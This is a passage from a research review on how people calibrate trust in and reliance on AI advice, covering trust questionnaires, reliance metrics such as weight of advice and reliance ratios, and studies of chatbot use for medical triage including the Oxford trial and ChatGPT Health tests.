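There is less evidence on whether an error in one subject lowers trust in another. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested whether distrust spreads between types of question, and reported a fall in trust for the type with misleading confidence scores. BERT's predictions in the study by Vafa and colleagues suggest that distrust can spread further when the failed question looks easy. A wrong answer to a basic question about colour is more likely to change what people expect on a complex chemistry question than a right answer, which has little effect. If so, a user might stop trusting a chatbot on pensions after it miscounts the days in a course of antibiotics, but perhaps not after it gets a rare disease wrong. Neither study tested whether distrust spreads between health and finance.

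However, lower trust in an AI may not change how much people rely on it. *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, a synthesis of earlier studies, found that when reported trust dropped, reliance did not consistently change to match. It also found that few studies had measured reliance after an AI's performance got worse.

### Learning without feedback

Participants in these experiments quickly found out whether an answer was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) calls for more attention to this kind of learning. But patients and savers rarely get such clear feedback. A sore throat, for example, usually clears up whether or not the chatbot's advice was good. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 14% of users could not say whether they had ever encountered a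 factual error in an LLM's answer. One wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected."

A short run of good answers is weak evidence that an AI is reliable. Suppose a chatbot is right about pensions 70% of the time. If its errors are independent, it has about a 17% chance of getting five answers in a row right, so a saver who checks five and finds no mistakes could easily overrate it. Ten right answers in a row would be much stronger evidence, since the chance of that is about 3%. She could check ten answers about tax rules in an afternoon, but if she makes one large investment decision a year, ten outcomes will take a decade, and market movements will make it hard to tell whether most of the advice was good.

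People who stop using an AI get no feedback that could change their minds about it, so in Dreyfuss and Raux's model of repeated choice, complete non-use can always sustain itself. A person who gave up on chatbots in 2023 after a silly error about mortgage interest may still be avoiding them because of that error. People who trust an AI too much might at least notice its mistakes.

### When the system changes

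Someone who learned what a chatbot could do last year may now be using a different model. Lee and See would call this a problem of temporal specificity. An update can improve some abilities far more than others. In Kelly and colleagues' test of repeated questions, the score for understanding images rose from 30.5% with Claude Fable 5.1 to 62.4% with its successor, Fable 5.2, while the score for reasoning and language rose only from 81.5% to 83.3%. A user who had learned to distrust the older model with images would need to reconsider, but one who had judged it on written questions would not.

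Users don't always choose to switch models. While Kelly and colleagues were preparing their test, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Someone who doesn't follow such announcements could keep applying what they learned about the old model to the new one.

A newer model is not always more reliable than an older one. At its highest reasoning setting, which lets a model work for longer before it answers, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4% on repeated questions, compared with 83.4% for the older GPT-6 Astra. At the low setting, the newer model's score fell by at least 18 points, to about 73%, while the older model's fell by only 2.5 points, to about 81%. The gap between the two at the low setting could be due to chance. A person who tries a model at one setting and then uses it at another may misjudge it even if the company hasn't changed the model.

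Dreyfuss and Raux extended their model to an AI that improves over time. In the model, people who project human difficulty onto the AI adopt it later than they should. Once it impresses them enough, they also use it for tasks that people still do better. Dreyfuss and Raux derived this mathematically and did not test it in an experiment. If it holds for savers, someone who dismissed chatbots for failing at simple sums might later be so impressed by a sophisticated investment plan that they stop checking the arithmetic.

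## Measuring whether trust matches accuracy

Researchers usually measure trust in AI with a questionnaire. The most widely used one comes from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), a report for the US Air Force that appeared in a journal in 2000. People rate 12 statements, such as "I am confident in the system", from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven express trust and five express distrust. Jian and colleagues treated distrust as the opposite of trust, so many researchers reverse the five distrust ratings and average all 12 into one score.

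Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested this scale on AI by showing 1,485 Americans two videos each, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. The AI performed well in one video and failed badly in the other. When it failed, the car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian, or the chatbot said that 50 is bigger than 5,000. Trust ratings depended strongly on whether the AI had performed well. Two scores, one for trust and one for distrust, fitted the answers better than a single score. A single average would hide cases where a person finds a chatbot useful but is still wary of it.

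However, the videos were an easy test. A scale can identify a chatbot that describes the sky as brown but still fail to distinguish one that is right 75% of the time from one that is right 85% of the time. Another problem, noted by expert reviewers for George Mason University's database of human–robot interaction scales, is that Jian and colleagues tested single words but published a scale of full statements, without reporting how they turned the words into statements.

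Newer questionnaires focus more closely on AI. *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (De Duro, 2025) presents a six-item scale, validated with 1,000 Americans, that covers reasoned and emotional trust. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) uses an 11-item scale from 2023 that separates trust in an AI's competence from "human-like" trust in its goodwill and integrity. For *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025), researchers gathered 63 items from older scales, then interviewed users to find what those scales had missed.

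None of these scores is enough to identify overtrust by itself. Suppose two savers both average 5.5 out of 7, but one uses a chatbot that is right about pensions 95% of the time and the other uses one that is right 60% of the time. The second saver is more likely to trust her chatbot too much. But even with both accuracy figures, we can't be sure, because nobody has established what score would be appropriate for a chatbot that is 60% accurate.

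Questionnaires are also a limited guide to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they would rely on an AI tended to follow its advice more often, but questionnaire answers explained only about 18% of the variation in how often people followed it. Even a questionnaire that predicted this perfectly wouldn't show whether the advice they followed was correct.

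### Comparing estimates with accuracy

A more direct method is to ask people how often they think the AI is right and compare their estimate with its measured accuracy. Suppose a man thinks a chatbot answers 85% of health questions and 60% of finance questions correctly, and the true figure is 75% for both. He overestimates its accuracy by 10 percentage points on health and underestimates it by 15 on finance. The average of +10 and −15 is −2.5, which makes him look almost perfectly calibrated even though both estimates are off by at least 10 points. The average size of his errors, ignoring direction, is 12.5 points, which is a much better summary. But it doesn't show that he trusts the AI too much on health and too little on finance, so researchers should also report each domain separately.

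Whether trust matches accuracy depends on how accuracy is measured. Ventura and colleagues, in their study of skin-lesion assessments, compared people's ratings with several benchmarks, including the system's overall accuracy, its accuracy on the cases each person saw, and the share of melanomas it caught. These benchmarks can differ greatly. If 5 moles in 100 are cancerous, an app that labels every mole harmless is right 95% of the time but misses every cancer. A user who estimated its accuracy at 95% would be correct, but would be unwise to rely on it.

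Researchers can also ask for a percentage for each answer instead of one for the whole domain. They then group answers that received similar percentages and calculate the *expected calibration error*:

ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |share of answers that were right − average stated confidence|

The man's 12.5 points comes from the simplest case, with two groups of equal size. The same formula measures a model's calibration if the model's stated confidence replaces the user's. Each group needs many answers for the result to be informative. If a perfectly calibrated person says "80%" about five answers, the chance that exactly four are right is only about 41%, so small groups usually show a calibration error even when the person is perfectly calibrated.

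A person can have a low calibration error and still be unable to spot mistakes. Someone who knows that a chatbot is right 80% of the time could say "80%" about every answer and have no calibration error, yet have no idea which answers are wrong. Researchers often measure discrimination by calculating how likely a person is to give a randomly chosen right answer a higher percentage than a randomly chosen wrong one. The result is 50% for someone who is guessing and 100% for someone who always tells them apart. A person could also have perfect discrimination and poor calibration, for example by saying "60%" about every right answer and "50%" about every wrong one. Steyvers and colleagues used both measures in an experiment on displayed confidence, which a later section describes.

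### Measuring whether people follow advice

When advice is a number, researchers often measure reliance by the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a saver thinks she needs £300,000 to retire, a chatbot suggests £400,000 and she settles on £340,000. Her weight of advice is 40,000 ÷ 100,000, or 0.4. Ignoring the chatbot would give 0 and adopting its figure would give 1. The measure breaks down when the advice matches the initial estimate, and can give extreme values when the two are close. It also doesn't show whether she was right to move. If she really needed £310,000, the advice made her estimate worse, but if she needed £400,000, she should have moved further. (A later section on pension portfolios uses a related measure, *pass-through*.)

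Researchers can check each decision against the right answer when the questions are yes-or-no. Suppose a saver answers 100 such questions about pension tax, sees an AI's answer to each one, and then gives a final answer to each. She never changes an answer the AI agrees with.

| Initial answers | Questions | What she does | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | Keeps her answer | 50 |
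| Only the AI right | 30 | Switches in 18 | 18 |
| Only the saver right | 10 | Keeps her answer in 4 | 4 |
| Neither right | 10 | Keeps her answer | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 72 |

A user who would have scored 60 without the AI scored 72 with its advice. But she would have scored 80 by copying all of the AI's answers.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) describes several simple measures that researchers could apply to her answers. Her final answer matches the AI's in 84 of the 100 cases (the *agreement fraction*). She switches to the AI's answer in 24 of the 40 cases where they first disagree (the *switch fraction*), and her final answer is right in 22 of those 40. The agreement and switch fractions don't show whether the AI was right when she followed it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance. Eight reported the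 agreement fraction and eight the switch fraction, alongside other measures.

A common way to measure overreliance is to count how often people end up with the AI's answer when it is wrong. In the example, the AI is wrong 20 times, and the saver ends up with its answer in 16 of those cases, or 80%. But she had already made the same mistake by herself in ten of the 16, so the AI led her to the wrong answer in only six.

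Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore leave out cases in which the person and the AI agree at the start. They calculate two ratios from the rest:

- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the person switches to the AI's answer, out of those where only the AI was right. For the saver, this is 18 ÷ 30 = 0.6.
- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in which the person keeps their own answer, out of those where only the person was right. For the saver, this is 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4.

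Someone who always made the right choice would score 1 on both ratios. The ratios are most informative together. The saver switched in 60% of the cases where the AI was right and 60% of the cases where it was wrong, so she would have done equally well, on average, by settling each disagreement with a random draw that favoured the AI 60% of the time. In yes-or-no tasks, two ratios that add up to 1 always mean that the person did not distinguish the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, however much they relied on it overall.

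In a study by Schemmer and colleagues, about 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, before and after seeing an AI's verdict. Among those who saw the verdict without an explanation, relative AI reliance was 0.30 and relative self-reliance was 0.72. This means they switched to wrong advice 28% of the time, almost as often as they switched to right advice (30%). They seem mostly to have kept their own answers whether the advice was right or wrong, although the researchers took the 0.72 as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. This group's accuracy was 55.5% before the advice and 53.9% after it.

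A measure that combines right and wrong advice can also improve when people get no better at telling the two apart. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong. If an AI is right more often than not, people can raise their overall score by following it more. The saver could go from 72 to 80 this way, but her relative self-reliance would fall to zero.

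The weight of advice, the switch fraction, and the two ratios from Schemmer and colleagues all require people to answer before they see the advice, as they did in 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review. Few people write down their own diagnosis before they ask a chatbot about a symptom. Ventura and colleagues cite evidence that committing to an answer first reduces overreliance, so people may overrely on AI more at home than in these experiments.

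### Two ways to lose accuracy

The saver's results seem contradictory. She did worse than the AI alone, which suggests that she should have followed it more, but she also gave up a right answer for a wrong one in six of ten cases, which looks like overreliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that such contradictions arise because the usual definition of appropriate reliance doesn't separate following the AI at the wrong rate from following it in the wrong cases.

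Guo and colleagues define a person's *reliance level* as the share of disagreements in which they choose the AI's answer. The saver's is 24 out of 40, or 60%. They then compare her score with three others:

- The *baseline* is the better of two simple policies, always following the AI or never following it. Here it is 80.
- The *benchmark* is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information as the saver, interprets it perfectly and picks whichever of the two answers is more likely to be right.
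- The *mis-reliant benchmark* is the best score the ideal decision-maker could get while following the AI exactly as often as the saver does.

The gap between the last two is the *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The gap between the mis-reliant benchmark and the saver's own score is the *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

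Suppose first that each question contains enough information to work out who is right. The ideal decision-maker would choose the right answer in all 40 disagreements and score 90. It couldn't earn the other ten points because the framework only allows a choice between two answers, and on those questions both are wrong. If it could follow the AI only 24 times, it would be right all 24 times. It would keep the saver's answer in the other 16 disagreements and be right in ten of them, for a total score of 84. The saver scored 72, so she lost 6 points by following the AI too rarely and 12 by following it in the wrong cases.

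The paper then divides each loss by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, which is 10 points here. This gives a reliance loss of 0.6 and a discrimination loss of 1.2. They add up to more than 1 because the saver scored below the baseline.

The result changes if nothing about a question indicates who is right. The AI is right in three-quarters of the disagreements, so the best policy is to follow it every time and score 80. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow it in only 24 cases would have to pick them blindly and would expect to score 72, the same as the saver. All 8 points that she lost are now reliance loss. The benchmark is also no higher than the baseline, so the losses can't be divided by the difference between them and can only be reported in points.

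Real cases usually fall in between. Suppose the AI often gets recently changed tax rules wrong, and the saver can see which questions involve them. The AI is right in 23 of the 24 disagreements about older rules, but in only 7 of the 16 about new ones. The best policy is to follow it on the older rules and ignore it on the new ones, which scores 82. She also followed the AI 24 times, so all 10 points she lost are discrimination loss.

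| What the question reveals | Benchmark | Mis-reliant benchmark | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is right | 90 | 84 | 6 | 12 |
| Whether the tax rule is new | 82 | 82 | 0 | 10 |
| Nothing useful | 80 | 72 | 8 | 0 |

The saver behaves the same way in all three rows but needs different help in each. If she can learn nothing useful from the questions, she should learn that the AI is usually right when it disagrees with her. If the age of the rule matters, she needs to know that, and encouraging her to trust the AI more or less in general would not help. Schemmer and colleagues similarly distinguish systematic errors, which people may learn to recognise, from random ones, which they can't.

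Researchers often don't know how much a case reveals about the right answer, especially when every case is a different piece of text. Guo and colleagues suggest calculating upper and lower limits for the benchmark. For the upper limit, they assume each case fully reveals the right answer, as in the first row. For the lower limit, they group similar cases and check that any pattern holds in data they set aside.

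Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that the AI's explanations failed to help because they made people rely on it too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. These results used the upper limit, which assumes that people could in principle have spotted every error, but Guo and colleagues report that the lower limit supported the same conclusions.

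In another reanalysed experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from also using their answers. Participants therefore had almost no chance of beating the AI, however well they judged its advice.

### Experiments that don't define the right decision

If a forecast gives a 70% chance of rain, taking an umbrella is sensible even if the day turns out dry. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, use a similar example to argue that researchers should judge a decision by the information a person had rather than by how it turned out. In the last row of the table above, the best policy leads the saver to accept wrong advice in all ten cases where only she was right. An experimenter who counted those cases would conclude that she relied far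 too much on the advice, although she could not have done better with the information she had.

Hullman and colleagues say that researchers can call a decision flawed only if participants had enough information, in principle, to work out the best one. Participants need to know what their options are, how the researchers will score their decisions, and how the information on the screen relates to the truth. Hullman and colleagues checked 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. This requirement applied to 39 of them, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten of the 39 gave participants enough information in at least one version of the experiment, and seven did so in every version.

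The other studies may still be useful. A randomised experiment can show that an AI made people more accurate even if nobody told them how accurate the AI was, but it can't show that they relied on the AI irrationally. Critics think the standard is too narrow. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* objects that it excludes decisions with no settled right answer, a problem a later section discusses for pension portfolios.

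For questions that have a right answer, an experiment should pay people according to the same rule that the researchers use to analyse the results. Only seven of the 39 studies clearly did so throughout, and 14 paid everyone a flat fee. Schemmer and colleagues met this standard by paying 12 cents for each correct answer and measuring accuracy. If the aim is to measure trust rather than decisions, the payment should reward accurate estimates of the AI's performance. Ventura and colleagues paid a bonus of this kind, so participants had no reason to report more or less trust than they felt.

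Participants also need a fair chance to learn how accurate the AI is on the cases they will see. Hullman and colleagues found that researchers often told participants the AI's accuracy in earlier tests, then showed them cases on which its accuracy was different. Schemmer and colleagues used an AI that was right on 86% of reviews in general, but they chose the experiment's reviews so that it would be right on only about half. They gave participants no accuracy figure and only two practice reviews with feedback. The participants' reluctance to follow the AI is therefore weak evidence that they trusted it too little.

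Telling people the AI's accuracy creates a different problem, because chatbot users rarely know it and researchers often want to study their guesses. Researchers could solve this by first asking people to estimate the accuracy, then revealing the true figure and observing how they use the advice. This would separate mistakes about the AI's accuracy from mistakes people make in using the advice once they know how accurate it is.

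Researchers also need to know how well people do without AI. They can measure this by asking each person for an initial answer before showing the advice, or by using a separate group that never sees any advice. Asking for initial answers lets them calculate Schemmer and colleagues' ratios, but may make people think harder than usual. Using a separate group avoids this, but shows only the average effect of the advice, not which answers it changed. An experiment that used both methods could measure how much asking for initial answers alters people's behaviour.

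The stakes of real use are the hardest thing to reproduce in an experiment. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 experiments used people without special expertise, often recruited online, and many gave them tasks that had little to do with their own lives. The review cites evidence that people overrely on AI less when a right answer is worth more to them. If so, someone who carelessly accepts an AI's verdict on a hotel review for a few cents might be more careful about a cancer diagnosis. But the review also reports that non-experts rely on AI more as tasks become more complex, which could make overreliance worse for the medical and financial questions that matter most.

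To measure whether people reject wrong advice, researchers have to show them some. They can't ethically tell a patient with real chest pain that it is only indigestion, but they can recruit people who face a real decision and ask them about cases like their own.

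## Members of the public using chatbots for medical decisions

Between August and October 2024, researchers at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 UK adults written, fictional medical cases and asked them to decide what to do as though the symptoms were their own. Bean, Payne and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

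Three doctors wrote the ten cases, which included a brain haemorrhage, gallstones and a common cold. They revised each case until they agreed which of five actions, ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance, was right. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants had to choose an action and name every condition they thought relevant. The researchers counted a participant's list as right if it included at least one condition from the doctors' lists.

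The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used an LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) without knowing which one. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a website they trusted, such as the NHS's. Each group produced 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full text of the cases to the models with no participant involved.

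| Model | Named a relevant condition alone | Mentioned one when talking to participants | Chose the right action alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |
| Average | 94.9% | 68.6% | 56.3% |

Participants who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 76% higher. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the cases were.

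### Where the right answers went

The models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the whole case, but mentioned one in only 69% of conversations with participants. Participants named a relevant condition in about a third of their final answers. The rate therefore fell by about 26 percentage points before or during the conversation, and by at least another 34 between the conversation and the final answer.

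Much of the first loss came from incomplete descriptions. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. Seven of these participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, but the other nine never did. One participant with the gallstones case did not tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term *preformulation gap* for the difference between a patient's vague account and a description a clinician could use. Most tests of medical AI miss this gap because they start from a description that is already organized.

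Two participants with the brain haemorrhage case sent GPT-4o similar messages describing a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and correctly told the other to seek emergency care. Only one of the messages mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, a warning sign of this kind of bleed. In an NPR report, *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026), Bean says that the person sent to hospital had called it "the worst headache I've ever had". He adds that doctors learn to ask about symptoms that patients don't realise they should mention. With GPT-4o, the participants had to know to mention the sudden onset themselves.

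The models also made mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, a model started with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones when the participant gave more detail. In two others, a model focused on an incidental term, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model gave a participant part of a US phone number and recommended calling Australia's emergency line.

The second and larger loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct. Random picks from the suggestions would have been correct about 34% of the time, so participants were barely better than chance at telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

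### Trust and communication

An incomplete description is a communication failure that changing the user's trust in the chatbot would not fix, but it does change how much trust the chatbot deserves. GPT-4o chose the right action in 65% of cases when it had all the facts. A woman who hasn't mentioned that her headache came on suddenly should trust its advice less than that figure would suggest, but she doesn't know that she has left out anything important. She needs to estimate how accurate the chatbot is given what she has told it, which she can't learn from any published test score.

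Choosing among the chatbot's suggestions is closer to a problem of trust, because users have to tell correct suggestions from wrong ones. Participants also seem to have relied on the models too little. A participant who copied down every condition the chatbot mentioned would have scored about 69%, twice what participants actually scored. This is partly because the scoring was lenient and counted a list as correct if it included one right condition, however many wrong ones it also included. A patient with a long list of possible illnesses would still have to decide whether to go to hospital.

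It is also unclear whether participants considered the right condition and rejected it, or never took it in. Bean and colleagues describe the problem as models failing to convey correct suggestions effectively, which would again make it a communication failure. They did not record participants' answers before the conversation, so the two reliance ratios from the previous section cannot be calculated.

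The trial's direct evidence about trust is thin but suggestive. One participant justified a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another deliberately held back information to use later as a test of the model's suggestions, which is a reasonable way to check a chatbot but leaves it with less to work from. After the task, participants who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend LLMs to friends and family for medical purposes, even though they had done worse on conditions and no better on actions. (A later section covers how people rate medical answers written by AI.)

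The models were also, on average, right about conditions 95% of the time but right about what to do only 56% of the time. If a user looks up the conditions a chatbot suggests and finds that they fit her symptoms, she still has little evidence that its advice to wait until Monday is right.

### Comparing a model alone with a model in use

The headline comparison between 95% and 34.5% exaggerates how much accuracy falls when members of the public use the models. An expert quoted in heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement* calls the contrast somewhat misleading, because people with experience of LLMs probably wrote the queries for the models alone. The models also received a complete case written by doctors, which no patient could supply. The gap in choosing what action to take is much smaller, averaging about 12 percentage points, and for Llama 3 it could be due to chance.

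The usual substitutes for testing with people did not predict how participants would do. Bean and colleagues took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a test based on medical licensing exams. The models usually reached the 60% pass mark. In several instances, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions for a case that fewer than 20% of its users got right.

The researchers then replaced the participants with simulated patients played by GPT-4o. These did better than the real participants, with 61% naming a relevant condition and 57% choosing the right action. Their choices also varied far less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did. Their scores for naming conditions had no relationship to those of real participants. A company that tested its chatbot only with simulated patients could not have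 found out which cases people would struggle with. Doctors who use AI also often do worse than the AI alone (see the next section).

The trial is limited by the age of its three models, which all date from 2024 or earlier. OpenAI told NPR that it has since corrected some of the problems in the version of ChatGPT the researchers used. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests, but say it is unclear whether people who use them will also do better.

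The other limit is that participants were not ill. They received a flat £2.25, so they lost nothing by answering carelessly. They also read their symptoms off a page, whereas a real patient has to notice them, possibly while frightened or in pain. But a real patient can answer follow-up questions that the written case doesn't cover, and has a much stronger reason to keep asking questions.

### How accuracy varies within medicine

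OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Within four days, researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, had tested how well it judged the urgency of medical cases (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*). They used 30 scenarios, each written once with symptoms alone and once with findings such as blood results added. They ran each of these 60 cases in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race and whether a friend had played down the symptoms. This gave 960 responses, with no human users involved.

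Three doctors set the right level of urgency for each case. Half of the cases had a single right answer.

| Right advice | Responses | ChatGPT Health's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48% |

In the result that made the news, ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies, advising patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. But this figure represents 33 of only 64 responses, which covered just two conditions. ChatGPT Health underestimated a severe asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in five of 32.

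In a separate set of 128 responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta, ChatGPT Health never underestimated the urgency of an emergency. Pooling the two sets lowers the failure rate to 17%. Neither figure measures how often ChatGPT Health misses real emergencies, because the cases were not chosen to match those that users bring to it.

ChatGPT Health recognised emergencies with well-known signs but did badly when the danger was in how the illness was likely to progress. In the asthma case, it identified an early sign that the patient was not breathing well enough but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

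It is hard for a user to know which medical questions to trust a chatbot with. Someone who tests it by describing a stroke will get excellent advice, and the experiments on generalisation suggest that she may then trust it with an asthma attack. To know that she shouldn't, she would have to recognise that asthma can get worse in ways the chatbot underestimates, and if she could do that, she would have little need to ask it how urgent her illness was.

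She also can't correct for the errors by always assuming that her problem is more urgent than the chatbot suggests. That would help with the asthma, but ChatGPT Health already rated 65% of the minor cases too high, mostly by recommending unnecessary routine appointments. It is still sensible to be cautious when a symptom could be serious, because an unnecessary appointment does far less harm than a missed emergency.

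A rule based on symptoms is easier to follow than one based on the chatbot's accuracy. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) advises people with worsening or concerning symptoms, such as chest pain, shortness of breath or a change in mental state, to seek care directly instead of relying only on a chatbot. This advice would probably have covered the patient with asthma, but it may not have covered the one with ketoacidosis, who reported thirst, nausea and frequent urination.

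Giving ChatGPT Health test results and other findings raised its accuracy from 55% to 78%, mainly because it sent fewer people with minor illnesses to the doctor. In emergencies, the findings made no clear difference, and it rated slightly more cases as less urgent than they were with the findings than without them. All five of its errors on ketoacidosis occurred when the case included blood results. Patients who upload their results may therefore have reason to expect better advice about a sore throat, but not about ketoacidosis.

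ChatGPT Health was least predictable with suicidal patients, who were supposed to see a banner linking to a crisis line. For one patient, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the case gave only symptoms, but in none of 16 when the researchers added normal test results. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite Lee and See to argue that people cannot learn when to rely on a system this inconsistent.

### Objections to the test

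OpenAI said the study did not represent how people use ChatGPT, according to Riddle. The researchers had required ChatGPT Health to pick one of four letters, told it to use only the information in the message, and barred it from asking questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that an open conversation might have produced more qualified advice. But they argue that their test was lenient, since real users leave out symptoms, as the Oxford trial showed.

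In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much the format mattered. They gave the same 60 cases, in one version each, to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They could not test ChatGPT Health itself because it was not available in Australia, where they work.

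With the original instructions, the six models rated 17% of emergencies too low. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, the figure rose to 50%. When they kept the patient's words but again required a single-letter answer, it fell to 21%. ChatGPT Health got one of the same four emergency cases wrong, which is a fairer comparison than the 52% figure.

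The models' free-text answers may have scored worse partly because of the scoring method, so these results don't show that the advice itself was worse. Two LLMs assigned each written answer to one of the four levels. Every answer they marked as too low had told the patient to be seen the same day, which they scored as "within 24–48 hours", one level below an emergency. Many of these answers were conditional, but the scoring counted only the main recommendation. For ketoacidosis without test results, for example, the models typically told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. Because each format produced a new answer, the researchers can't say how much of the difference came from the advice and how much from the scoring.

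The effect of answer format isn't consistent either. In an earlier experiment with their own cases, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that three of five models recommended emergency care for an asthma attack in every free-text answer, but in no more than 24% of trials when they had to choose a lettered option. The researchers originally concluded that natural conversation improves the models' performance, but withdrew that general claim after the second experiment.

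Some of the disagreement is medical. The three Mount Sinai doctors judged that the asthma patient clearly belonged in the emergency department, but the doctor who audited the answers did not agree. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures, so the 52% figure depends heavily on who is right about this case.

The objections weaken the 52% figure, but the user still has a hard task. In 60% of the models' free-form answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient had to check or report, and 37% of the answers included a direct question. A doctor might begin the same way, and this is safe if the patient reads to the end, does the check and replies. The Oxford participants often left out symptoms and lost track of correct suggestions, so they might also have missed the condition for going to hospital. *CARE-Bench* (2026) warns about answers that mix self-care advice,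 emergency warnings and follow-up questions, because a worried reader may not know which to act on. It also cites KFF's finding that, for 41% of people who use AI for health information, a major reason is to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider.

### Newer models and real patients

Newer models still differ in how often they miss emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three of them on questions about breathing problems. In high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 rated the urgency too low in 8% of responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. Each figure comes from 50 responses, and the study involved no patients.

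The same model can also give different advice about the same symptoms. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* reports a study in which researchers entered identical cases into several versions of ChatGPT more than once. GPT-5 gave both right and wrong answers to 42% of the cases. Accuracy rose by an average of four points when the researchers took the least urgent of a model's answers to each case, which suggests that the models overstated urgency more often than they understated it. The researchers warn patients not to choose the least urgent answer themselves, because they could miss a real emergency.

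Studies with real patients have begun, but they measure different things from the Oxford trial. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies at Google in which a total of 163 people asked an LLM about their own health. Participants valued being asked for more context, even when it delayed the answer. The researchers then built a chatbot that asks such questions first, and participants in a blinded comparison rated it more helpful and more relevant than an ordinary one. Asking questions first addresses the main communication failure in the Oxford trial, but the higher ratings don't show that people made better decisions.

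In a later study, a Google chatbot took medical histories from 98 patients at one hospital while doctors watched. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), the doctors never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons, but they stepped in to correct or supplement up to six conversations. Google's parent company paid for the study, which did not compare the chatbot with any other way of taking a history. Because a doctor supervised every conversation, the patients' trust in the chatbot mattered much less than it would at home.

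*Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study closer to everyday use, which looked at what patients intended to do and what care they received after using an AI platform built to assess symptoms. The platform reduced patients' uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of health services. This is encouraging for specialised tools, but a general chatbot that leaves users to decide what to mention may not have the same effect.

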